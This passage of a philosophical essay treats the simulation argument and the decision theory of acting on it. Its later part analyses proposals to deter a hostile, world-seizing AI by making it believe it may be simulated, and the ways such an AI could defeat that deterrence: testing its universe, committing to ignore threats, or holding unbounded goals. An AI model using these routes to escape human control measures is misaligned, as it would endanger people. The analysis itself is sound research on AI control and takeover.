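The rest is counting. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, $f_I$ the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor-simulations, and $N_I$ the average number that the interested ones run. Each simulation contains about as many people as one original history, so the number of people per history cancels out. Among everyone with experiences like ours, the fraction who live in simulations is

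$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\, f_I\, N_I}{f_P\, f_I\, N_I + 1}.$$

Suppose that only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that only one in a hundred of those is interested, and that the interested ones run a million simulations each. Then $f_P f_I N_I = 100$, and $f_{sim}$ is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. To bring it below a half, $f_P f_I$ would have to be less than one in a million. Since $N_I$ could be much larger than a million, at least one of these must be true:

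1. Almost no civilisations like ours reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument does not establish which of the three possibilities is true. Bostrom (2025) remarks in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that people often accept the argument and add that one of the possibilities is obviously true, but they disagree about which. Someone who is confident that technological civilisations destroy themselves can accept every step and still think that we are not simulated.

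Even if the third possibility is true, we need one more step to reach a conclusion about ourselves. Bostrom's *bland indifference principle* says that if you know that a fraction $x$ of people like you live in simulations, and nothing else you know bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you are should be $x$. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30 per cent of the population carries it and you have never been tested for it, your credence that you carry it should be 0.3. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly between the three possibilities, which makes the credence in being simulated about one third. In 2025 he would only call it "substantial".

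### From belief to concern

Suppose that simulators are running our world to study the causes of wars. Our world could end if they lost interest in wars, if the price of computing rose, or if a rival research group wanted the machine. A person who cares only about the home world therefore has a reason to hope that the simulators stay interested, can still afford the computing and keep control of the machine. That person would want them to keep it even if the rival group's research were more worthwhile.

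Bostrom describes several ways in which simulators could act on us. If something went wrong, they could rerun the last few seconds or edit the brains of people who noticed. They might stop the simulation when we are about to become posthuman, because a posthuman civilisation could take too much computing power to simulate. In 2025 he added that they could end a civilisation that took too much computing power without ending the individuals in it. They might also reward or punish people for how they behave, perhaps in an afterlife. The simulators would have the same reason to behave well, because they couldn't be sure that they weren't simulated themselves. So would the people in the *basement*, the level that nobody is simulating, because they couldn't know that it was the basement. Bostrom imagines an ethical code that everybody would therefore have an interest in obeying.

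Someone who obeyed the code only for this reason would value the simulators' moral opinions only indirectly. An afterlife at the simulators' own level complicates this classification, because the person's reward would then lie outside the home world as first defined. The natural fix is to count any place where the person's life continues as part of the home world.

How much should anyone give up for the sake of all this? Suppose an agent has a credence $q$ that its world is a simulation. Some act would raise the chance that the world continues by $d$ if it is a simulation, and would have no effect on that chance otherwise. Continuation is worth $V$ to the agent, and the act costs $c$ either way. Then the act pays if

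$$q \times d \times V > c.$$

If $q$ = 1/3, as in Bostrom's even split, $d$ = 0.001 and $V$ = 1,000, the act's benefit is about 0.33, so it is worth giving up 0.2 for it but not 0.5. But $d$ is very hard to estimate because it depends on what simulators want.

### Hanson's advice to simulated people

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, tried to infer what simulators want from why people make simulations now. Some simulations serve research, but he thought the great majority of historical simulations would be for stories and entertainment. He imagined one that lets a future guest attend a party at the turn of the millennium. It might last one night and include only the people in the building. If the guest wandered into the city, the program might erase the people at the party and replace them with passers-by. A simulated person who knew this and wanted to live wouldn't save for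 retirement, but would make sure that the guest had a good time and didn't leave.

We don't know anything so specific. But Hanson argues that a decision should rest on a weighted average over all the situations one might be in, and that even vague guesses about simulators can tilt the average. He offers the following advice, all of it "all else equal":

| If simulators tend to | then you should |
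|---|---|
| run short simulations | live more for today |
| simulate distant people only crudely | care less about effects on distant people |
| want entertainment | be funny, heroic, strange or otherwise dramatic |
| prefer pivotal people and events | try to take part in such events |
| play the parts of famous people | keep the famous people around you happy |
| reward and punish on moral grounds | live in a way that they would praise |

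The advice about distant people and living for today is a response to what the simulators might do, and doesn't involve influencing them. The rest of the advice in the table is meant to give simulators a reason to keep us running or treat us well, so it requires that we can influence them as well as they us.

Hanson also considers the case where every simulation faithfully copies all of human history, including the indefinite future. Then nothing we did would make a simulator cut our world short, and learning that we live in a simulation would matter only to people who want to influence "real" history or to have "real" people think well of them. These people would value something at the simulators' level for its own sake.

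Bostrom thinks Hanson's points may be sound, but that they are "quite weak" and other considerations partly outweigh them. He advises simulated people to do roughly what they would do anyway, such as brushing their teeth and being kind.

### Greene on what might get a simulation stopped

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, warns against creating ancestor-simulations. If simulated people can run simulations, whose inhabitants run more of them, the computer in the unsimulated world has to do an unlimited amount of work. Programmers today usually terminate a runaway program, and our simulators might do the same to us. They could instead change our physics so that our simulation computers failed, or change our psychology so that we never wanted to build them. But if they are running our history to find out what would have happened under slightly different conditions,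 these changes would spoil the results.

He illustrates the decision with a scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that simulates millions of variations of her own past. The program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs it. She assigns a value of 1 to running it in the unsimulated world, −1 to running it inside a simulation and 0 to not running it. If the unsimulated Margaret would run it, nearly all Margarets are simulated. Margaret expects the others to decide as she does because they have the same reasons.

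Suppose that her credence in being simulated, given that she runs the program, is 0.99. Evidential decision theory then values running it at 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.98, so by that theory she should not run it. Causal decision theory uses her present credence $p$ that running the program would terminate her, and values running it at $(1 - p) - p = 1 - 2p$, which is positive if $p$ is below a half. But $p$ rises as she inclines towards running the program, because she becomes more confident that she is simulated, and it falls as she inclines against running it. Some causal decision theorists conclude that their theory yields no stable recommendation. Greene finds it intuitively irrational to run the program.

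If Margaret expects to refuse for reasons that the basement Margaret would share, she should conclude that nobody ran the program and that she isn't simulated. Greene extends this to humanity, tentatively suggesting that we should believe we live in the basement and refrain from creating ancestor-simulations. The belief depends on our refraining, so it doesn't make running the simulations safe.

We don't know that our simulators would stop us, whereas Margaret knows what her program does. Greene answers that scientists don't accept even small risks of total destruction. If a safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had found a 0.001 per cent chance that it would cause a giant implosion, the rewards would have had to be extreme for the research to continue.

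Greene makes a similar argument about experiments to discover whether we are simulated. Physicists have proposed looking in high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid. Finding none would prove little, because a better simulation would leave no such signs. But a positive result could change history so much that our world would no longer be useful for studying the simulators' past. He compares the experiment to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette.

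Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a decisive test if one existed, but he doubts that we could design one. Superintelligent simulators are unlikely to use a crude grid, and they could fake the readings.

Greene and Bostrom both exempt philosophy from the warning, because people in the basement would have the same discussions. *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, argues at more length that people who simulate universes have probably thought a great deal about whether they are simulated themselves, and can't panic every time people in one of their simulations raise the question. Hanson suggests that it might be a problem if too few of us discussed it.

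### Tomasik on the near and the far future

Some altruists think that nearly all the good they can do lies in influencing the next billions of years, because those years could contain so many minds. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Brian Tomasik argues that if we are in a simulation, it will probably not last that long, since one long simulation uses the computing power of many short ones. Efforts to shape the far future would then be wasted, but helping somebody today would still do good. This argument does not require simulators to react to anything we do.

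To compare the two, let $E$ be the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the next century or two, and $N$ the amount in the average future of a civilisation about to colonise space. $F$ is the fraction of that future experience which belongs to simulations of planets at our stage. $D$ is a discount for how much harder it is to influence the far future, and $T$ measures how much more a unit of experience there matters, for example because it is more intense. Tomasik's ratio of the value of long-term work to that of short-term work is

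$$\frac{L}{S} = \frac{T \times D}{E/N + F}.$$

If nobody ever simulates planets like ours, $F$ is zero, and the ratio grows without limit as the future gets bigger. If $F$ is above zero, the ratio can never exceed $TD/F$. A bigger future raises the stakes, but it also contains more simulations of people in our position, so we are less likely to be the originals who can influence it.

Tomasik's rough guesses are $T = 10^4$, $D = 10^{-3}$ and $F = 10^{-6}$, and he thinks $E/N$ may be below 10⁻³⁰. These numbers still favour long-term work, making it about 10⁷ times as valuable as short-term work, but the ratio would be at least 10³¹ if there were no simulations. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that $F$ is anywhere near his guess, this doubt about simulations raises the ratio only about a hundredfold, to 10⁹.

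Tomasik stresses that the guesses could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. But the formula doesn't depend on a disputed theory of how to locate oneself among copies. He gets the same ratio whether he asks how likely he is to be the original or treats himself as all of his copies at once, in which case a good deed today happens in every simulation that contains him.

He does discuss one way we might affect the simulators' world. He wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals, but an Earth with fewer animals might take less computation to simulate. The simulators could use the freed computation to run more Earths, with more suffering animals. If 99 per cent of the computation goes on soil, water and other lifeless things, halving plant growth would free only about 0.5 per cent, so he thinks having fewer wild animals would probably still do good. The simulators' computation matters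 to him because of animals in other simulations, which he values for their own sake and which an agent with purely indirect concern would ignore.

### When the reasons cancel

The rule for whether an act is worthwhile was based on the assumption that all simulators would respond to it in the same way, but some may want the opposite of what others want. A simulator who wants drama might keep a colourful world running, while one who is studying ordinary life might stop it as unrepresentative. Greene's experiment could ruin a study of twentieth-century politics. But simulators who suspect that they are simulated too might very much want to know what happens to a civilisation that discovers it is in a simulation, and might stop the simulations in which nobody tries to find out.

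Let $r$ be the agent's credence that its simulator, if there is one, favours the act. A simulator who favours it makes continuation more likely by $d$, and one who dislikes it makes continuation less likely by the same amount. The act now pays if

$$q \times d \times V \times (2r - 1) > c.$$

With the earlier numbers, $q \times d \times V$ was 0.33. If $r$ is 0.6, the act is worth 0.07, and if $r$ is 0.5, it is worth nothing. For the act to outweigh a loss of 0.2, $r$ must be above 0.8. The reasons for and against the act can also cancel when one kind of simulator is more likely than the other. Suppose 60 per cent of simulators favour the act and would raise the chance of continuation by 0.001, while 40 per cent dislike it and would lower the chance by 0.0015. The expected increase, 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006, then equals the expected decrease, 0.4 × 0.0015 = 0.0006.

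A similar objection is often made to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A different god might punish people for believing on those grounds. Greene replies that his own argument uses only finite values, so a remote possibility can't outweigh everything else, and we can compare the evidence for each hypothesis in the usual way. This is correct, but we still need the evidence. Large finite stakes also make the answer very sensitive to $r$, and nobody knows enough about what simulators want to estimate $r$ to within two percentage points. If $V$ is a million, the act is worth about 6.7 when $r$ is 0.51 and about −6.7 when $r$ is 0.49.

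We can't conclude that $r$ must be exactly 0.5 just because we know so little. Bostrom's indifference principle doesn't support this, because it concerns how to divide your credence over which person you are, and he explicitly declines to extend it to every case where one lacks evidence for one hypothesis over another. So an agent may reasonably favor a value above or below 0.5, but it needs a reason to do so.

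Limited resources are a promising basis for predicting what simulators would do, because any simulator that has them must economise. This supports Tomasik's assumption that most simulations are short, whatever their purpose. It also gives some support to Greene's view that unlimited nesting of simulations is dangerous, though simulators might prefer to restrict our computers instead of shutting us down. It helps much less in deciding whether we should try to be entertaining. If we became posthuman, our own reasons for running simulations would be evidence about other simulators' reasons, but ours is the only civilisation we can study so far, and it hasn't run any such simulations.

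Simulators could also give us direct evidence that we are simulated, for example by displaying an announcement in a window in the sky, or by rewarding some kind of behaviour so reliably that we noticed. Bostrom gives little weight to reports of glitches, because error, illness and fraud would lead people to make such reports even in an unsimulated world.

Tom Davidson's 2026 post, *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, proposes that simulators with very different purposes might share an interest in who ends up with power after the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can), what they value, and whether they want to make deals with civilisations they can never contact. Any simulation of our period would provide this information. Someone who ran the simulation for fun could sell the information to neighbours who want to make such deals.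 These neighbours might then run fewer simulations themselves.

People who replied to him doubted several steps. One thought we can't be very sure such trade is possible while decision theory is so unsettled. Another noted that people constantly produce information that would be useful to somebody and don't sell it. Also, if simulators rerun events until they get an entertaining result, what they learn about real civilisations will be less reliable and so worth less.

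If Davidson is right, many simulators would have a reason to keep our world running at least until it was clear who had won. That would break the symmetry slightly in favour of continuation. It wouldn't help us decide how to behave, because a buyer of information wants an accurate picture of us and has no obvious reason to prefer that we act in a particular way. It also wouldn't protect us once the winner was clear.

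### Creating simulations in order to be in one

Some people have proposed that humanity create a great many simulations whose inhabitants enjoy a long and pleasant afterlife. If civilisations like ours tend to do this, then most people like us are in such simulations, and we probably are too. So by building them, we would learn that we will probably have an afterlife ourselves.

Suppose that our credence in being in a pleasant simulation is 0.9 if we build such simulations and 0.1 if we do not, that the afterlife is worth 50 to us, and that we give up 10 to build them. Under evidential decision theory, building has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35 and not building has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 = 5, so we should build them.

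A causal reasoner will reply that we are either already in such a simulation or not, and that building simulations of other people can't put us in one. Whatever credence $p$ we now have that an afterlife awaits us, building is worth 50$p$ − 10 and not building is worth 50$p$, so we should not build. The proposal resembles giving up smoking to get the news that one lacks the gene for cancer. The benefit the builders hope for is not indirect value in the sense defined earlier, because their project does not cause the event they want.

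The causal reasoner might still build for other reasons. One is terminal concern for the people who would enjoy the afterlife. Another is the hope that our own simulators are watching and reward generosity, which would be an ordinary causal effect with all the uncertainty about $r$ that comes with it. There is also Greene's worry that simulators terminate worlds which start simulations of their own. (The same kind of evidence could serve as a threat, if someone promised to simulate an agent and punish the copies for disobedience.)

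An evidential reasoner also needs the correlation to be strong. Our decision is evidence about our simulators only to the extent that they resemble us and faced a similar choice, so it is very optimistic to assume the jump from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Could a simulator end anyone's experience?

All of these calculations assume that our experiences stop if a simulator stops our world. The physicist Markus Müller denies this in *Algorithmic idealism* (2025). He proposes that an agent is a *self state*, roughly the pattern of information that makes up the agent at a moment, including its memories. Many brains and simulations may represent the same self state, and the agent is not located in any particular one of them. On this view, the probabilities of the agent's next experiences depend only on its self state. The law that sets them gives high probability to whatever an ideal method of inductive reasoning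 would predict from that state, which is the simplest continuation of the regularities in the agent's past.

The number of copies then makes no difference, so Müller rejects the step from "most people like us are simulated" to "we are probably simulated". He thinks it makes no literal sense to ask whether an agent "really" lives in the basement or in a perfect simulation of it, because the agent is not fundamentally in either.

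Müller gives the example of Charlie, an agent in a simulation that runs without any input from outside. If you switch off the machine, Charlie disappears from your screen. But her own orderly world is still the best explanation of her past experiences, so she should expect to go on experiencing it. Müller says such a simulation is more like a film than a zoo, because destroying it does its characters no harm.

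Interfering with the simulation can also fail to affect Charlie. If you insert a malicious rabbit, the Charlie on your screen will meet it. But a history that is orderly until a rabbit appears for no reason takes more information to specify than one that stays orderly, so the Charlie you knew will probably go on experiencing the world without the rabbit. The one who meets it will be what Müller calls a *probabilistic changeling*, a conscious agent with Charlie's memories whose next experiences were very unlikely from Charlie's point of view.

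If this is true, most of the concern about simulators is unfounded. Whether an isolated simulation continues makes essentially no difference to what its inhabitants experience, so $V_K(x)$ and $V_K(\text{not-}x)$ are equal when $x$ is the simulator's decision to stop it. Nor could the simulator reward or punish the inhabitants of an isolated simulation for what they did. Müller allows that the claim that one is in a simulation can be meaningful if information keeps leaking in from outside. A simulator who intervened in a regular way could presumably leave a pattern that the inhabitants would detect by induction, and that simulator's wishes would still have indirect value.

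It is hard to know how much confidence the theory deserves. Müller has worked out a simple mathematical version, but he acknowledges that its application to simulations still needs rigorous proof. By his own account the prediction is private, so nobody outside can check whether Charlie went on experiencing her world after the machine was turned off. Someone who is unsure about the theory can treat it as one more dependency hypothesis. If they give it a credence of 0.1 and assume that the simulation is isolated, the value of preventing a shutdown falls by a tenth, and the act that was worth 0.33 is worth 0.30. The concern becomes negligible only if one is nearly certain that Müller is right.

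## An AI that may be inside a simulation

An AI, like a person, could worry that it lives in a simulation, and people might be able to give it reason to. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using this to restrain a hostile AI. Under his plan, people would make a public promise before anyone had built an AI that could take over the world. They would promise that if they later build a powerful AI that shares their aims, they will use some of its resources to simulate the hostile AIs they might have built by mistake. Each simulated AI will find itself in what looks like our world, with humanity at its mercy, and the simulators will reward it only if it spares the people there.

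A hostile AI that had really taken over the world would know about the promise, but might be unable to tell whether its world was real or simulated. It would then have a reason to spare humanity just in case. Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, calls this a possible "last line of defense". He thinks it would probably fail but may be worth attempting given the stakes.

People can keep the promise only if the danger has passed, because if a hostile AI has taken over, nobody is left to run simulations. The people who run the simulations therefore live in a different scenario from the people the simulations protect, and for the promise to work, the AI has to take both scenarios seriously. It must think that people could have built a safe AI, that they would then have kept their word, and that it couldn't tell their simulation from reality.

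### When the AI would obey

Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI can achieve at most 1 unit of value, by its own standards, if it is real and does as it likes. Sparing humanity would reduce this by 0.001. If it is in a simulation, it gets 0.01 units for obeying and nothing for disobeying.

| | The AI is real | The AI is in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| It spares humanity | 0.999 | 0.01 |
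| It does not | 1 | 0 |

If $q$ is its credence that it is in a simulation, sparing humanity is worth $0.999(1-q) + 0.01q$ and not sparing humanity is worth $1-q$. The AI does better to obey if

$$0.01\,q > 0.001\,(1-q),$$

which holds when $q$ is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

This is ordinary causal reasoning, because in a simulation the AI's obedience would cause the reward. But a real AI with a credence of 0.2 that it is in a simulation would also spare humanity, even though it would never receive the reward, so its belief in a causal link protects people just as well if the belief is false.

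To see where a credence of 1/11 might come from, suppose that one in a hundred civilisations like ours builds a safe AI and then runs ten simulations, each containing one hostile AI, while each of the others ends up with one real hostile AI. Every hundred civilisations then produce 10 simulated hostile AIs and 99 real ones. By Bostrom's indifference principle, each hostile AI should have a credence of 10/109 that it is simulated, which is just above the 1/11 needed.

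In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) suggests that one of the first AIs with general intelligence might come to believe on its own that it may be in a simulation. It could reason that people would simulate many AIs like it before daring to run one in the real world. Its makers could encourage this belief, for instance by telling it that they had simulated its precursors. The belief would work like an off-switch that the AI could not guard.

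However, Casper notes that the belief may fade if no simulator ever intervenes. Suppose the AI starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is in a simulation, and thinks simulators would reveal themselves with a probability of 0.1 in any given year. Each year in which they don't multiplies the odds that it is in a simulation by 0.9, so after 22 years its credence is below 1/11. Simulators who want lasting protection for people would therefore have to demand something early. They could reward only AIs that, while still unsure, alter themselves so that they will never harm people. *Message to Any Future AI*, a text written for AIs to find, argues that an AI is probably in a test of its benevolence with an unknown number of levels. If so, an AI that discovered it was in a simulation could not be sure that the world outside was not also simulated.

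### Reasons an AI might not believe it

Nelson lists several ways an AI could be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it thinks about simulations. Its programmers, confident that their own world is not simulated, might give it that belief as an axiom, or an evolutionary process might favour AIs that act as though they were real. Nelson considers these AIs irrational in one sense, since AIs in their position would on average achieve more of their goals if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. But he also observes, in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), that people never change their behaviour in response to simulation arguments, and that the reason for this may apply to other intelligent beings.

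An AI could also look for evidence that it is in a simulation. Nelson relays a correspondent gwern's suggestion that it might run enormous computations to find out whether its universe has limited computing power. The simulators would then have to discourage the experiment or fake its result.

Michael Vassar, commenting on *Things that could go wrong*, added that the AI might have reasons we don't know of to think that a different type of simulation is more common. Simulators' opposite wishes would partly cancel out, as they would for humans trying to please simulators. If 60 per cent of the simulators who might be running the AI reward it with 0.01 for sparing humanity, and the rest give it the same reward for being ruthless, the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/3.

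Nelson mentions that an AI using something like evidential decision theory might even create many simulated copies of itself. If it treated the copies well whatever they did to humanity, it could take its own decision as evidence that it was one of them and would be treated well too, much like the people who would build pleasant simulations in the hope of an afterlife.

### Where the reward has to be

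Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of an arbitrary goal. Whether anyone can deter it depends on which paperclips it values.

If simulated paperclips count toward the AI's goal, the simulators can reward it inside the simulation by letting it keep running and make some. This works more naturally for other goals, such as finishing a long calculation, which a simulated computer can fully achieve. An AI with goals of this kind may care only about its home world, so that the simulators' decisions matter to it only through their effects on that world. Rewarding it may also take few resources.

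A second AI might not count simulated paperclips as paperclips. The simulators can still reward it by building a paperclip factory in their own universe, and if the factory is worth 0.01 to it, the threshold is still 1/11. But this AI fails the fixed-home test, because it would want the factory even if everything in the simulation stayed the same. It places terminal value on paperclips in the simulators' universe, and it cares about its conduct in the simulation only because the simulators are watching.

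Nelson also considers an AI whose goals refer to things "outside any simulation". A reward at the simulators' level would satisfy this AI only if the simulators are not simulated themselves. If the AI gives that a probability of one half, the reward has an expected value of 0.005, and the threshold rises to 1/6.

Finally, an AI may count only paperclips in its own world, and only if that world is unsimulated. Both entries in the right-hand column of the table are then zero. Sparing humanity is worth $0.999(1-q)$ and not sparing it is worth $1-q$, so the AI disobeys whenever its credence $q$ that it is in a simulation is below 1. It might be almost certain that it is in a simulation and still destroy the people there, because its choice affects the number of paperclips it counts only if its world is unsimulated.

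### Bounded and unbounded goals

Casper distinguishes *satiable* goals, which an agent can achieve completely or almost completely, from *insatiable* ones, such as a utility proportional to the number of paperclips. An AI with an insatiable goal may think it is probably in a simulation but act as if it were in the real world, because it could achieve much more there. An AI with a satiable goal has less to gain from being ruthless in the real world.

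Suppose that a real AI could acquire a billion units of resources but would have to give up a million of them to spare humanity, and that the simulators offer a simulated AI ten thousand units for sparing humanity. If the AI's utility is proportional to its resources, it risks a hundred times as much as it could gain, so it spares humanity only if its credence that it is in a simulation is above 100/101. Now suppose that its utility is $x/(x+100)$, where $x$ is the number of units. This is always below 1, and the simulators' ten thousand units bring it to 0.99. Losing a million units out of a billion lowers it by only about 10⁻¹⁰, so the AI spares humanity if its credence is above about one in ten billion.

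The bound makes a difference only if the AI can get close to it. If the 100 in that formula were a trillion, utility would still have an upper limit, but a billion units would leave the AI far below it, and the threshold would go back to about 0.99.

If utility is proportional to resources at the simulators' level, running more simulations doesn't help. On a fixed budget, running ten times as many simulations multiplies the odds that the AI is in one by ten, but divides the reward for each AI by ten. The ten simulations in the earlier example, at 0.01 each, would use up a tenth of everything a successful civilisation owned, if it owned as much as a hostile AI could have taken. In November 2007 Nelson had a much smaller promise in mind, at most about 0.00001 of humanity's later resources. If half of all civilisations succeed and each spends that much, the promise deters such an AI only if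 sparing humanity means giving up less than 0.00001 of what it could otherwise have had. The Earth may well be a smaller share of the reachable universe than that, but the AI might also lose time or take risks by leaving people alone. Nelson's 2012 list includes the problem that the two sides cannot cooperate at all if even a tiny change in the AI's behaviour requires it to give up more than people are willing to offer.

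Infinite stakes make the problem worse. Vassar pointed out that an AI might assign a small probability to an infinite payoff that it could get only if it were not in a simulation. It would then act as if it were not in one, whatever finite reward the simulators offered.

### Will people keep the promise?

Once people have a safe AI, they no longer need to deter a hostile one, and simulating it takes resources they could use for something else. They might lose the desire to keep their promise to simulate it or, if the promise was vague, keep it in some trivial and convenient way. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* calls this a "credibility gap". It also lists reasons for people to break the promise in good conscience. For example, a simulated AI might escape, or later ethical rules might forbid creating intelligent beings for this purpose.

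Nelson's "Open Promise" of 2007 tries to make the commitment easy to keep. After building a safe AI, people would ask it to look for promises that met certain conditions and then fulfil the best one. The promise must take almost no resources to fulfil and require nobody to do anything they consider blatantly unethical. Humanity must also have benefited from committing to it without knowing its text. Lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50 per cent to just under 49.9995 per cent would be enough of a benefit. Nelson acknowledges that the promise could be unnecessary, because a safe AI might run the simulations anyway.

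A hostile AI that read the promise would have to decide how much evidence it provided. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes a similar test to encourage strong agents to protect weak ones. A commenter on it objects that such pledges would give a superintelligence little evidence about how common these simulations are, especially if people made them only to influence it. The commenter adds that a powerful civilisation that had already solved the problem of controlling AI would have no reason to run such tests. The objection is weaker if people sincerely want to protect their counterparts in less fortunate scenarios, because they could still want this after the danger had passed.

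### Ignoring the threat

Before it learns anything about the outside world, the AI could alter itself to ignore all threats from simulators. The simulators would see this as soon as they ran it, and they would have no reason to keep simulating AIs of that kind, since the simulations would change nothing. If the AI could count on them to stop, it could be confident that it was real, and it would get the full 1.

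But the simulators may carry out the threat regardless, in which case an AI that commits to ignoring them does no better than one that simply disobeys. If its credence that it is simulated is 0.5, an AI that commits can expect 0.5, while an AI that obeys can expect 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5045. An AI that foresaw this would not commit. Yet simulators who persist would spend resources on simulations that no longer deter anyone, and the AI may doubt that they would do so. Each side wants the other to treat its commitment as fixed. People can make their promise before the AI exists, but the AI has to guess whether they will keep it, because nobody in its world can show that they will.

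Whether Nelson's proposal is a threat at all is also disputable. His 2012 list mentions an AI that regards this kind of deterrence as "coercion" and has a policy of ignoring it or retaliating. If the AI cares about the total number of paperclips at the simulators' level, the promise is an offer. The simulated AI would never have existed without the promise, so it loses nothing it would otherwise have had by disobeying, and it gains some paperclips by obeying. Another AI might care about how much it can expect to achieve itself. If nobody ran any simulations, it would be sure of being real and could expect 1, whereas with a credence of 0.5 that it is real, the best it can expect is 0.5045. The simulators have made things worse by its standards, and it has some reason to ignore people who do that.

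Torturing disobedient AIs would be a threat. Nelson noticed that the philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a human version in 2004. In it, the villain Dr. Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not have surrendered.

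### Armstrong's switch-on scheme

Nelson wants an AI to take simulators seriously, but Stuart Armstrong looked for ways to build one that would largely ignore them. His *Acausal trade* (2017), a series of online posts, is about deals between agents who cannot communicate. Each does something for the other because it predicts the other will do the same. An AI that made such deals would spend some of its resources on the goals of distant strangers, which its makers might not want.

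His first scheme rewards the AI only for the extra utility that arises because a chance event, $X$, switched it on. $X$ might be the start button working, which is almost certain. Agents in a causally disconnected universe can't observe whether the button worked. They can only predict what the AI would do if it were running, so they offer the same deals either way, and the AI isn't rewarded for what they contribute.

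Suppose the AI could produce 100 units of what it wants. If it gave up 10 of them to help a distant partner, the partner, predicting this, would produce 50 units for it. An ordinary maximiser compares 90 + 50 = 140 with 100 and accepts. Armstrong's AI subtracts whatever would have existed if the button had failed. If it is the kind of AI that accepts, the partner's 50 units would have existed even then, so it counts only 90. If it is the kind that refuses, it has nothing to subtract and counts all 100. It therefore refuses.

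Another way to try to prevent such deals is to give the AI causal decision theory, but a participant in the discussion of *Acausal trade barriers* argues that this theory is unstable and that nobody is sure what an AI that started with it would end up using. Changing what the AI values might work even with a stable decision theory.

If the AI is in a simulation, the simulators can defeat the scheme, because the button is simulated too and they can see whether it worked. They can give the AI a reward of 50 units if it starts up and does what they want, and nothing if the button fails. The reward then exists only because of $X$, so the AI counts it in full and again compares 140 with 100.

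This can happen even if the AI is real. It may be unsure whether it is real or was created by simulators in a universe with no causal connection to the real one. If it acts on that uncertainty, it gives up resources to please those simulators, in effect trading with them even though they can't affect it.

### The realism factor

Armstrong proposes to fix this by building the laws of physics into the AI's goal. The goal changes from "human flourishing" to human flourishing in a universe that roughly obeys the known laws, lasts at least some number of trillion years, and limits how fast information can travel. A simulation that met all these conditions would be indistinguishable from the real world, and the people in it would matter morally just as much.

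If every other universe counted for nothing, however, the AI would be helpless in one. It would ignore all miracles, however convincing. If the voice of God came from every electron at once, it would put this down to an unlikely quantum fluke. Armstrong therefore prefers to multiply the utility $U$ of each world $w$ by a factor $r(w)$, which measures how realistic the world is. The factor is close to 1 for very plausible worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones. (In its effect on choices, this is equivalent to lowering the prior probability of those worlds, provided that the AI can't change $r$ by its own actions.)

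Applied to the earlier example, the factor shrinks the reward for obedience in a simulation and leaves the real cost alone. The AI now obeys if

$$r \times 0.01 \times q > 0.001\,(1-q).$$

| Realism factor for simulated worlds | Credence above which the AI obeys |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/11 |
| 0.1 | 1/2 |
| 0.01 | 10/11 |
| 0.001 | 100/101 |
| 0 | never |

With a factor of 0.01, an AI that became certain it was in a simulation would still choose sensibly, because multiplying every outcome by the same positive number doesn't change how they rank. But it would need strong evidence that it was in a simulation before it acted on the possibility.

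The simulators could respond by offering more. A hundredfold increase in the reward, from 0.01 to 1, would cancel a factor of 0.01 and bring the threshold back to 1/11. If the AI's utility had no upper limit, they could cancel any factor above zero this way. Armstrong therefore recommends a bounded utility for which getting within 10 per cent of the maximum isn't hard. But such a bound also reduces what the AI loses in the real world by making a concession. With the utility $x/(x+100)$ from the earlier example, a factor of 0.01 raises the threshold only from about one in ten billion to about one in a hundred million. The AI would still do favours for simulators it thought very unlikely to exist, as long as the favours barely set back its real goal.

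Armstrong concedes that any such design must rule out acting as though one were in a simulation, which is a real loss if we are in one. Suppose that the AI shares its makers' goals, that its credence in being simulated is 0.5, and that the simulators would give a reward worth 0.01 for an act that loses 0.001 in the real world. Without the factor, the act has an expected gain of 0.005 − 0.0005 = 0.0045. With a factor of 0.01, the AI calculates 0.00005 − 0.0005 = −0.00045 and refuses, so its makers miss the reward if they are all in a simulation.

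The design would also weaken Nelson's last line of defence. Armstrong's AI is meant to have good goals, and its indifference to simulators stops strangers from bargaining with it. If its makers got the goals wrong but the realism factor right, the AI would be hostile and would spare them only if it was more than 10/11 sure that it was in a simulation.

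## A predictor influenced by civilisations in its own hypotheses

In the simulation cases so far, whoever ran the computation could affect the people inside it. In 2016 Paul Christiano described a case in which the influence goes the other way. Suppose people build a machine that predicts its next observations by treating every possible computer program as a potential explanation of its past ones. Some of those programs describe universes that contain civilisations. Christiano argued that such a civilisation could work out that somebody elsewhere relies on these predictions, and could then arrange events in its own universe to change them.

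### The universal prior

The machine in this argument uses a rule that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, usually called the *universal prior* or the Solomonoff prior. To state it, write the observations as a string of bits $x$ and choose a universal machine $U$, which is a computer that can run any program. As Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the prior probability of $x$ is

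$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

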